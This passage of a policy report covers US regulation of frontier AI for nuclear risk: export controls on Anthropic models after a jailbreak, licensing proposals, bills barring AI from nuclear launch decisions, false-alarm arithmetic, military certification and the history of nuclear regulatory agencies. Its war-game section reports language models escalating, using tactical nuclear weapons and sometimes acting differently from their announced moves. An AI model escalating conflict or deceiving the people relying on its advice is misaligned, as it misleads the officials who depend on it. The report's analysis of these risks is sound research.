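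The 30-day period was a compromise between the 90 days allowed in a draft and the 14 that companies wanted, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Under its explicit terms, the order does not authorise any compulsory licence. The definition of a covered model does not include nuclear knowledge, so a model that could help design a nuclear weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

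Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a much stronger power when it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also says the software flaws found with the jailbreak were minor and that other public models could find them.

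The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that its most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs an export licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about selling chips to China, but had never applied one so broadly.

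The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing future models, and report malicious activity (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US*, 2026). The department kept the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

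OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it widely only after the administration agreed in July. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe this arrangement as licensing in practice. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

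For 18 days, Anthropic needed an export licence to give foreigners access to its two models, so the description was literally true of them. OpenAI had no such legal duty, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The arrangement lets the government delay a release, as a regulator could, but it lacks the features that make a licence predictable, such as a published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August, but it was still secret in October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

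The June action also shows that the government already has an emergency power it could use against nuclear risk. If NNSA found that a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the Commerce Department could act under a law written partly to prevent that, so its legal position would be stronger than in a dispute over software flaws. But export controls apply only to foreigners, so a company that could verify its customers' citizenship might keep serving Americans, including one planning an attack.

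### Is approval before release worth it?

The main argument for a licence is that nobody can recall published weights, so any check has to happen before release. This argument is weaker for models that stay on the company's own computers, because the company can switch them off, as Anthropic did with two models on the day it received the order. Users would still have kept any dangerous information they had already obtained. A sensible licence would therefore be much stricter about publishing weights than about selling access.

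A licensing requirement would also bind the least careful developers. Amazon chose to test its model for radiological uplift and fix the problem it found, but nothing in federal law would have stopped it from releasing the model unchanged. Some developers support binding rules. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, though it may expect to fare better under such a process than it did under the order of June 12.

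Critics answer that a regulator cannot license models for nuclear risk if it cannot measure that risk. Existing tests of models' nuclear risk are immature, as Gupta and colleagues' smuggling exercise shows, and the more relevant tests of weapon design are largely classified. This is a good reason not to write a detailed standard into law yet, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because the government licensed reactors for years before engineers could estimate the chance of a meltdown. It relied on cautious physical requirements, such as strong containment buildings. Comparable requirements for AI might include removing sensitive weapons research from training data and screening conversations for signs of weapons work, as Anthropic does with the classifier it built with NNSA.

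Licensing can also protect large companies from competition, since they can most easily afford the lawyers and tests. The threshold in S. 2938 reduces this problem. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million, so few small firms would be covered. But a small company that substantially modifies a large model might be covered, because the bill counts it as a developer. Congress could exempt changes that do not affect dangerous abilities, though someone would have to check whether a change affects them.

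The risk of political abuse is harder to dismiss, and groups that rarely agree have raised it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could demand concessions on what models may say before approving them. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that the June order could allow the government to punish companies in conflict with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes a similar argument but still recommends that Congress give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

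The same danger exists without a statute, as events in 2026 have shown, and a narrow law would probably reduce it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the June action relied on powers never designed for AI and gave Anthropic no due process. Bullock favours a framework of published safety plans and independent audits, without a general requirement for approval before release. This would restrict companies less than licensing would, but the auditors would need security clearances to judge nuclear tests.

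The most serious practical objection to licensing is that foreign models could escape it. S. 2938 covers anyone who deploys a large model for use in US commerce, but the United States would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company that posts its weights online. An American firm that hosts those weights unchanged might not count as a developer. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warns that limiting the release of American models could slow US innovation and help Chinese rivals sell theirs.

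If the government blocks an American model and an equally capable foreign one appears nine months later, licensing has delayed access to that capability by nine months. The delay is useful if the government uses it to make lasting improvements, such as replacing the caesium machines in hospitals. Otherwise the main effect may be to move customers to a model with weaker safeguards. This objection to licensing is weaker when American developers are well ahead, and when the government restricts only a model's help with weapons and leaves the rest available.

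### Would the courts allow it?

The president probably cannot create a compulsory licence by executive order. Just Security argues that the administration would need authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block a licensing system without it.

A licence created by Congress would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it would probably survive, because they expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine that no human can read as an argument. In the 1990s, an appeals court considering export controls on encryption software drew a similar distinction between readable source code and machine code. No court has yet decided a case on the release of AI weights.

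They are more doubtful about classifying AI research in the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies weapons research. Courts usually reject government bans on publication unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Licensing finished models is therefore legally safer than classifying the research.

Mark and Scher see speed as the largest obstacle to licensing. The Tennessee Valley Authority's construction permit took 16 months, and developers would replace many AI models in that time. A fixed time limit would help, and the 30 days the Biden administration once gave NNSA for a first evaluation is a reasonable starting point.

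### A narrower licence

Congress could add a limited licence for nuclear risk to S. 2938 with a few changes:

- name nuclear and radiological weapons as risks that the department must test for;
- require developers to wait for the results, up to a fixed deadline;
- let the Secretary block a release only after a written finding of material uplift;
- allow a quick appeal to a judge who can see classified evidence;
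- test models without their safeguards if the developer plans to publish the weights.

A developer whose model failed could fix it and apply again, as Amazon did with its own tests. The power to block a release would stay narrow, so an official who disliked a company's politics would have less opportunity to use it against the company.

Congress would still have to decide what happens if the department misses its deadline. If the developer could then release the model, an administration could weaken the licence by leaving NNSA short of testers. If the developer had to keep waiting, the same shortage could delay safe models for months. Release after 30 days is probably the better rule for models that stay on the company's computers, because the company can still withdraw them. Developers should have to wait for the department's decision before publishing weights, and Congress should fund enough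 testers to keep the wait short.

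## How can law and certification govern AI in the nuclear arsenal?

A licence makes little sense for nuclear weapons, because the government that would grant it also owns and operates them. The NRC can fine a power company or close its reactor, but fining the Defense Department would only move money between federal accounts, and no regulator could realistically suspend the nuclear force for breaking a rule. Congress can instead forbid the military to use AI for a stated purpose, or require a named official to certify a system before anyone relies on it, and in 2026 senators proposed doing both.

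### From a promise to a ban

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised that a human would stay involved in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond launch to warning and intelligence. But a later administration can drop this policy without asking Congress.

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and two colleagues introduced a bill to write part of the promise into law. It would have denied federal money for using an autonomous system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. Congress did not pass it.

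The U.S. Congress passed a weaker provision in December 2024. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the checking of orders and the principle that people must take positive action, such as turning a launch key, to carry out the president's decision. It also supports the "considered use" of AI in early-warning networks, communications and planning. The section is a statement of policy that sets no penalty, requires no test and makes nobody responsible for compliance.

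MeriTalk describes several stricter bills that Democratic senators introduced in 2026. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Defense Department from using AI to authorise a nuclear launch. Adam Schiff's HALO Act would write into law the existing policy against removing humans from decisions on nuclear use. It would also require a new review whenever an AI system changed significantly. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would forbid using AI to select nuclear targets or to carry out a launch or detonation.

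The version with the best chance of becoming law is narrower. On June 8, Coons and Reed, two of the senators who had asked for an investigation of the false report about the Chinese ship, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). It would bar the Defense Secretary from using AI for "the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". The Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA and extended the ban to the decision to detonate a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee approved the draft 18 to 9.

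| Measure | Launch | Targeting | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu bill, 2023 (not passed) | No money for autonomous launch without meaningful human control | Same condition | Not covered |
| Section 1638, 2024 (law) | AI "should not" weaken the need for positive human action | Supports AI in planning | Supports careful use |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 (proposed) | No AI in carrying out a launch or detonation | No AI in selecting targets | No ban, but senior approval may be necessary |
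| Coons–Reed bill, 2026 (proposed) | No AI in the decision to launch | No nuclear ban | No ban |
| Senate committee's NDAA, 2026 (proposed) | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate | No nuclear ban | No ban |

Which software is legal would depend on the wording. Suppose the president orders a strike and an AI program chooses the best communication link for sending the order. The committee's ban would not apply, because a person has already made the decision, but Gillibrand's ban on AI in the "execution" of a launch might. Now suppose planners use AI to search satellite images for mobile missile launchers and rank them by importance. Gillibrand's ban on selecting targets might cover the ranking, especially if planners usually accepted it, but the committee's ban would not.

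The committee's ban was still only a proposal in early December 2026. The House passed its version of the NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the NDAA and the defence spending bill together (Defense Daily's *Kaine*), which ties the AI provisions to a much larger dispute over spending. If the chambers fail to agree before early January, the next Congress will have to start again.

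### Three false alarms

None of these measures would forbid using AI to warn the president that an attack has begun. Yet the best-known nuclear close calls of the late Cold War began with faulty warnings, and people had full control of the weapons throughout.

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, without the president aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the warning within minutes.

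In June 1980 a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar put 2s in place of zeros in a count of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The number on the screens kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors again showed no attack.

In 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds triggered a false Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five, and ground radar had not detected any.

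The causes were misplaced data, a broken part, and a natural event the designers had not planned for. Officers caught all three errors because they could compare each alarm with evidence that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. An AI program that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment could make that comparison harder, because an error in the program would affect everything the officer sees.

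### Why most attack alarms are false

In a Senate report of October 1980, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks. No one has ever attacked the United States with nuclear missiles. Most alarms will therefore be false even if the detector is accurate, as with the classifier that searches for rare dangerous conversations.

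Suppose a warning program examines 1,000 harmless events a year, such as satellite launches, missile tests and sensor faults. It wrongly calls 1% of them attacks. The chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the program would detect 99% of real attacks. These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on the details:

False alarms: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 per year

True alarms: 0.001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.001 per year

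Only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real, even though the program classifies 99% of events correctly. The chance of attack is higher in a crisis, but even if it rose a hundredfold, to 1 in 10 per year, about 99% of alarms would still be false. Officers would also be more likely to believe an alarm during a crisis.

The usual protection is a second sensor that works differently. US practice is to look for confirmation from both satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and radar, which detects the missile in flight. If a radar program also has a 1% error rate and its errors are independent, it will confirm only 1% of the satellite program's false alarms:

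10 × 0.01 = 0.1 false alarms per year

About one confirmed alarm in 100 would then be real, a hundredfold improvement. But if both programs used the same AI model or learned from the same simulated attacks, and the radar program therefore repeated 20% of the satellite program's mistakes, there would be two confirmed false alarms a year. Only about one confirmed alarm in 2,000 would be real, so most of the benefit of the second sensor would be lost. Engineers face the same problem with reactor backups that can all fail from a single cause.

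### Obeying the ban and still misleading the president

An AI tool could comply with every launch ban in Congress, leaving people to make every decision and carry out the launch, and still contribute to a mistaken nuclear war. For example, a satellite might detect several bright flashes in a region with missile bases, and an AI program might report a 94% probability of attack. A second AI tool searches recent intelligence, finds unusual submarine movements and adds them to the report as supporting evidence. An officer with two minutes to respond approves the report. The president hears that several sources agree and orders a strike.

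The figure of 94% could be badly wrong even if the program worked as its designers intended. Real attack data don't exist, so developers would have to train the program on simulated attacks. If they used equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, its score would assume that the two are equally common. In the earlier example, only one event in a million is an attack. To correct the score, we multiply the odds it implies by the true odds:

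(94 ÷ 6) × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 1 in 64,000

Developers know how to make this correction, but they have to estimate how often attacks happen, which nobody can measure. A certifier should at least ask what attack rate the program uses and whether the officer can see it.

Human approval is a weak protection when people have little time. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. The system had not broken any rule about human control, because the crew decided whether to act on its recommendation.

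### Language models in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested how five language models behave in simulated crises. In each run, one model played the leaders of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each country's moves from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

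Newer models used nuclear weapons more often in a different game. Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported in early 2026 on 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own move and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever surrendered or fully gave way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

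These results don't predict what a model would do in a real crisis. The researchers wrote the scenarios and the list of actions, nobody could die, and a model may treat such a game as a contest to win. Payne's games also had no human group for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' overall choices were broadly similar to the experts', but they differed on particular actions and were sometimes more aggressive. The models also hardly changed their behaviour when the researchers described the players as pacifists.

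A launch ban would keep any of these models from making the final decision, but a staff officer could still ask one for options, and the options it leaves out may matter as much as the one it recommends. Payne's finding about deadlines is the most useful for testing, because a model that seems cautious in an evaluation without time pressure may give different advice when it has only ten minutes to respond. Testers should therefore use realistic time limits.

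### How the military certifies nuclear weapons

The Defense Department already has a demanding certification system for nuclear weapons. Its surety standards (surety means safety, security and control together) require "positive measures" to:

- prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear explosion in an accident;
- prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without a valid order;
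- prevent inadvertent arming or launch;
- keep weapons secure.

Designers must also keep a warhead's chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or plane crash.

The Air Force has its own nuclear certification process for aircraft, missiles, support equipment and software. Engineers check each design against detailed safety criteria. If software could affect a critical function, such as arming or launch, a team independent of the developer analyses the code for ways it could cause or allow an unauthorised action. Certified items go on a master list, and units may use only listed equipment with nuclear weapons. Units and their crews need a separate operational certification.

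Several officials can withhold approval. Air Force safety specialists can refuse to certify a design. A surety group that includes members from outside the Air Force examines the whole weapon system and proposes safety rules, which a higher level of the Defense Department must approve. Commanders can also withdraw a unit's certification. After a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007, the Air Force withdrew the responsible wing's certification for its nuclear mission until the following year.

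Nuclear certification is slow. The F-35A fighter received it in October 2023 after more than ten years of work. That pace may be reasonable for an aircraft that will fly for decades, but an AI model would be obsolete long before certification was complete.

The system also focuses on weapons and the equipment that controls them. US Strategic Command separately certifies that data from early-warning satellites and radars are good enough for assessing an attack. An intelligence analyst's general-purpose chatbot needs neither approval, although its output could reach the same commanders.

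### Can these methods assess software that learns?

Existing methods work well for keeping AI away from nuclear launch. A certifier can establish that a neural network has no connection to the launch controls, or that two people must turn separate keys, without understanding the network. These protections work however capable or unreliable the AI is, so Congress can reasonably expect the military to comply with a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons and to prove its compliance.

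They work much less well for an AI program that gives advice, because its only output is information and no lock can separate good information from bad. The independent code analysis would not help much either, because nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour to particular parts of the program. Neural networks are hard to approve as reactor safety software for the same reason.

Testing alone couldn't show that an AI system meets the numerical standard for warheads. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, testers would need about three billion trials without an error to show a failure rate below one in a billion. Weapon designers meet the standard by analysing how physical parts behave. For example, they design one component to fail safely in a fire before another can arm the weapon. Researchers don't yet have a comparable theory of how neural networks behave.

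A warning program could have a lower standard, since officers can reject a false alarm. In the example above, a program that examines 1,000 harmless events a year would need an error rate below 1 in 10,000 to produce fewer than one false alarm every ten years. Testers could show that by running about 30,000 varied trials without an error, which is feasible in simulation. But the result would be only as reliable as the simulation, and the Soviet engineers of 1983 would probably not have included that reflection from the clouds.

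Retraining causes the same difficulty here as in a power plant, because the master list would have to identify an exact version of the model and each retrained version would need a new review. The military could run a frozen model alongside the existing system for a year or more, without letting the model influence anyone, and compare the two. That would be slower than the Pentagon wants, but much faster than certifying an aircraft.

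### The review in the Senate bill

*Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's version of the NDAA, would create a similar certificate for military AI in general. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, or someone else the Defense Secretary chose, would have to verify a system before the department began developing it. Officials would check that commanders could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that there was a realistic plan for testing. Another review would follow before the military deployed the system.

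The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would also have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. Under the Coons–Reed bill, on which the committee based its text, testers would look for unexpected behaviour, try to attack the software, and test again after significant changes. But the administration proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. The new testing requirements will not achieve much if the office loses most of its staff.

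The committee made some useful additions. Operators would have to practise assessing threats manually in case the automated system failed, which would also make them better at recognising false alarms. They could report doubts about a system without fear of punishment. Elsewhere the committee weakened the original, replacing Coons and Reed's "continuous and rigorous human oversight" with "appropriate human oversight".

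Nuclear warning does not fit easily into this system, which was clearly written with drones and other autonomous weapons in mind. AI that isn't a weapon is assigned one of two risk levels, and a program that could mislead the president would be at the same level as one that handles medical records. The Coons–Reed bill also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from its reviews, but applies those reviews to any "artificial intelligence capability". Department lawyers could therefore argue over whether a warning program is exempt.

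The bill's reviews would be valid for three years and cover any "substantially similar variant" of a system. That makes sense for a drone with a new camera, but nuclear uses should have a stricter rule because a retrained AI model may look almost identical to the earlier one and still make different mistakes. Axios reported that a memo on the bill described human oversight and a manual override as necessary "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold" (Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026)). The bill would let the Secretary field some weapons without continuous human monitoring if they prove safer than supervised ones and no congressional defence committee objects. The nuclear launch ban has no such exception, though Congress could create one in another law.

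Gillibrand's bill would handle advice better. Its definition of a "high-consequence" system includes any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications. An Under Secretary, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior would have to approve such a system in writing, after testing and a legal review. The department would usually have to notify Congress 15 days before first using it. However, the drafting is confusing because the list of uses that the Secretary must designate as high-consequence mentions only nuclear targeting and launch, which the bill bans elsewhere. Congress would need to add nuclear warning to that list.

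An existing law could also miss warning software. The fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system is "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A tool for the small crews who assess missile attacks is an example.

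### A record of failures

The Senate committee also wants the Pentagon to keep a repository of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a similar programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Some version could therefore survive the negotiations.

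The repository may prove more valuable for nuclear safety than the launch ban. Officials can't judge a warning tool without knowing how often it is wrong, and one unit's near miss could reveal a flaw in software that other units use. The false report about the Chinese ship would be an obvious entry. With a repository, Congress would also have known the rate of false alarms in 1979 and 1980 without two senators having to investigate.

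The repository will only be useful if people report to it. Officers may fear that reporting will hurt their careers, and secrecy could keep nuclear incidents out altogether. Congress could require a separate classified section for warning and command systems, and a yearly count of incidents for the defence committees. The count should include alarms that officers quickly dismissed, because a rise in those could be the first sign that a model no longer suits current conditions.

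### The military's case for AI

Military leaders have good reasons to want AI in these systems. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine may take 15 minutes or less. Officers need part of that time to confirm the attack and reach the president. A program that cut three minutes from the analysis could give the president three more minutes to think. AI might also follow manoeuvring missiles that older software loses, spot a false message, or find a working communication link after an attack has destroyed others.

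This case is also stronger if AI reduces false alarms. Cutting the error rate in the earlier example from 1% to 0.1% would mean officers face one false alarm a year instead of ten. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI would help commanders make better decisions faster, while people would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

In 2019 analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons had left too little time for a president to respond, and proposed an automated system that could order retaliation. Their concern about time is serious, but such a system would make a false alarm far more dangerous. The United States also keeps submarines at sea that an enemy can't easily find, so a president who waits during a surprise attack may lose some land-based missiles but could still retaliate.

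A sensible limit would therefore let AI question an alarm, request another check or flag a failing sensor, but not raise the alert level unless a source that doesn't use the same model confirms the threat. AI could still wrongly dismiss a real attack, so officers would need to keep seeing the original sensor data. Even so, a missed warning is less dangerous than a false alarm, because the submarines could retaliate after an attack.

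In nuclear communications, AI could safely choose a message's route, provided that conventional cryptography still proves who sent it. AI should not decide whether an order is genuine, a check that Section 1638 already mentions as a safeguard.

### Does a launch ban only repeat existing policy?

Critics can fairly say that a launch ban would change nothing today, because the Pentagon does not propose to let AI launch nuclear weapons. A ban might even make things worse if members of Congress thought they had solved the problem and lost interest in warning systems.

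But policy can change quickly. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI and to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly to the Senate's NDAA would effectively override that order by keeping humans involved in the use of force. A launch ban would similarly prevent a future administration from quietly abandoning the nuclear promise. It would cost almost nothing and remove no capability the military says it wants.

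President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other governments may take that commitment more seriously if US law contains it, which would help American diplomats. However, neither they nor the United States could inspect the other's software.

Enforcement would depend mainly on Congress, because few people outside the government could bring a case in court and most of the evidence would be secret. The defence committees could demand documents or withhold money, as they do in other disputes with the Pentagon. But they would first have to learn about the violation, which is another reason to protect operators who report problems.

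Congress should pass the ban and then address "informing", a word in the 2022 policy that the 2026 text leaves out. A short addition to the NDAA could require the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to certify each version of any AI model that contributes to an assessment of nuclear attack. The certificate should state how often the model gives false alarms and what it assumes about the likelihood of an attack. The military should also have to keep at least one independent warning channel without AI, so that an officer with a few minutes to decide can check the AI's output against it.

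## When does a new agency work better than an existing one?

A new agency works best when the existing one has another job that conflicts with safety and experienced staff can move to the new one. In 1974, for example, Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, which removed a serious conflict of interest. In 1999 it gave the nuclear weapons programme partial independence inside the Energy Department, but an official panel later called the result a failure.

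### One agency with conflicting jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors and gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, by NRC historians Walker and Wellock (2010), concludes that these jobs were incompatible in a single agency.

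The AEC's officials cared about safety, but they felt more pressure to get reactors built. Utilities were reluctant to invest, and members of Congress threatened to make the AEC build plants itself if companies would not. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The conflict became public in 1956. A group of utilities had applied to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts warned privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the AEC was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners voted three to one to approve the permit, which they called "conditional" because the group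 still had to resolve the safety questions. They refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor. The reactor opened in the 1960s, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

After the dispute, congressional staff considered putting promotion and regulation in separate agencies but advised against it, mainly because a separate regulator would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead gave the expert panel its own legal basis, made its reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application.

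### What forced the split

By 1971 the AEC had a more serious problem because, in tests on a small model reactor, emergency cooling water had not reached the core as engineers had predicted. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that supervised it, because it feared licensing delays and a loss of support for its next reactor project. This secrecy probably harmed the AEC more than the test results did. When it eventually held hearings, they lasted 135 days and revealed that its own experts disagreed. The final rule made only small changes to the temporary one, though some were important.

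Other disputes damaged the AEC's reputation. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law. The AEC also chose an abandoned salt mine in Kansas for nuclear waste without studying the geology properly, and had to give up the plan. Even when it proposed cutting the radioactive releases allowed from plants by a factor of about 100, many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

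Supporters of nuclear power had their own reason to want a separate regulator. After the 1973 Arab oil embargo, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could focus on licensing and presumably do it faster. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) lists Representative Chet Holifield, who had attacked the AEC over the Lake Erie reactor, as the bill's sponsor. President Ford signed it as the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974.

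The act divided the AEC between the NRC, which took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Energy Department in 1977. Both agencies opened on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). They opened only 100 days after Ford signed the act, which was possible because the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff.

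At first, the staff and their work changed little. The important change was that officials responsible for promoting nuclear power could no longer overrule the regulators. But the split gave the regulators no new knowledge about reactors, and the accident at Three Mile Island happened four years later. The NRC did prove durable. Both it and the Energy Department survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s, which would have required Congress to change the law.

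Pressure to promote the industry can also return without a merger. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. This aim is reasonable but close to what Libby wanted in 1955.

### Partial independence at NNSA

In 1999 a House committee reported that China had stolen information about American warheads. Investigators also found that a scientist at Los Alamos had copied weapons data onto an unsecured computer network. A presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman concluded that the Energy Department could not reform itself. Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) that October, and the agency opened in March 2000.

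NNSA is "semi-autonomous", which means it belongs to the Energy Department but has its own chain of command. Its administrator answers to the Energy Secretary, who sets policy, but other department officials can't give orders to NNSA's staff. For example, if the department's security chief wanted a weapons laboratory to change how it guards plutonium, he would have to persuade the Secretary or NNSA's administrator to order the change.

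Congress hoped this would let NNSA concentrate on its mission. But the department and NNSA had overlapping offices for matters such as safety and security, so it was often unclear who was responsible for a mistake. The new structure also failed to prevent security failures. In July 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached a building that stored highly enriched uranium.

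Congress then created a panel to examine how the government managed its nuclear weapons work. The co-chairs were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. In March 2014 Augustine told Congress that the experiment with a semi-autonomous agency "has failed" (AIP, *Hearing Underscores Problems at the National Nuclear Security Administration*, 2014). The panel's final report that November called the existing governance "inefficient and ineffective" (National Academies, *Summary from the Study's First Report*). The panel made 19 recommendations. It wanted to bring NNSA closer to the rest of the Department of Energy, under a Secretary with clear responsibility for nuclear weapons, rather than make the agency fully independent.

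NNSA's new administrator, Frank Klotz, "categorically" rejected the finding (Jacobson, 2014, *New NNSA Chief 'Categorically Rejects' Suggestion That Agency Is 'Failed Experiment'*). He said the finding made recruitment harder and pointed to the agency's work on maintaining warheads. Klotz was defending his own agency, but the panel's evidence did not prove that the structure caused all the problems. Mies (2016) himself told Congress that the root cause was a loss of attention to nuclear weapons after the Cold War, which had left them "orphans" in both the executive branch and Congress. A fully independent agency might have been neglected too.

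At a 2016 hearing, members of Congress considered merging the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) fully back into the Department of Energy, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. Congress never did so, and NNSA is still semi-autonomous. NNSA took some steps to improve its management, and a later panel spent more than four years monitoring those steps and then made 16 more proposals.

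The NNSA case is a warning against creating an office that is only partly separate from its department. If Congress puts AI testing inside a department, it should state who can overrule the testers and who is responsible if they are wrong.

### Three ways to organise AI oversight

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for preventing AI from helping someone make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. It would have applied only to the largest and most advanced models, covering their training hardware, development and release. The senators had not settled who would enforce it. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, mentions "an agency or federal coordinating body". The basic options were a body to coordinate existing agencies, an existing department, or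 a new agency.

**A coordinating body** is the quickest option, because each agency keeps its own staff and powers. The testing taskforce that CAISI chairs already works this way, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model. Congress can give a coordinating body real power. For example, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) brings together several departments to review foreign takeovers of American companies. It has legal deadlines, and the president can block a deal. The drawback of a coordinating body is that departments may find it easier to reach a weak compromise than a clear decision.

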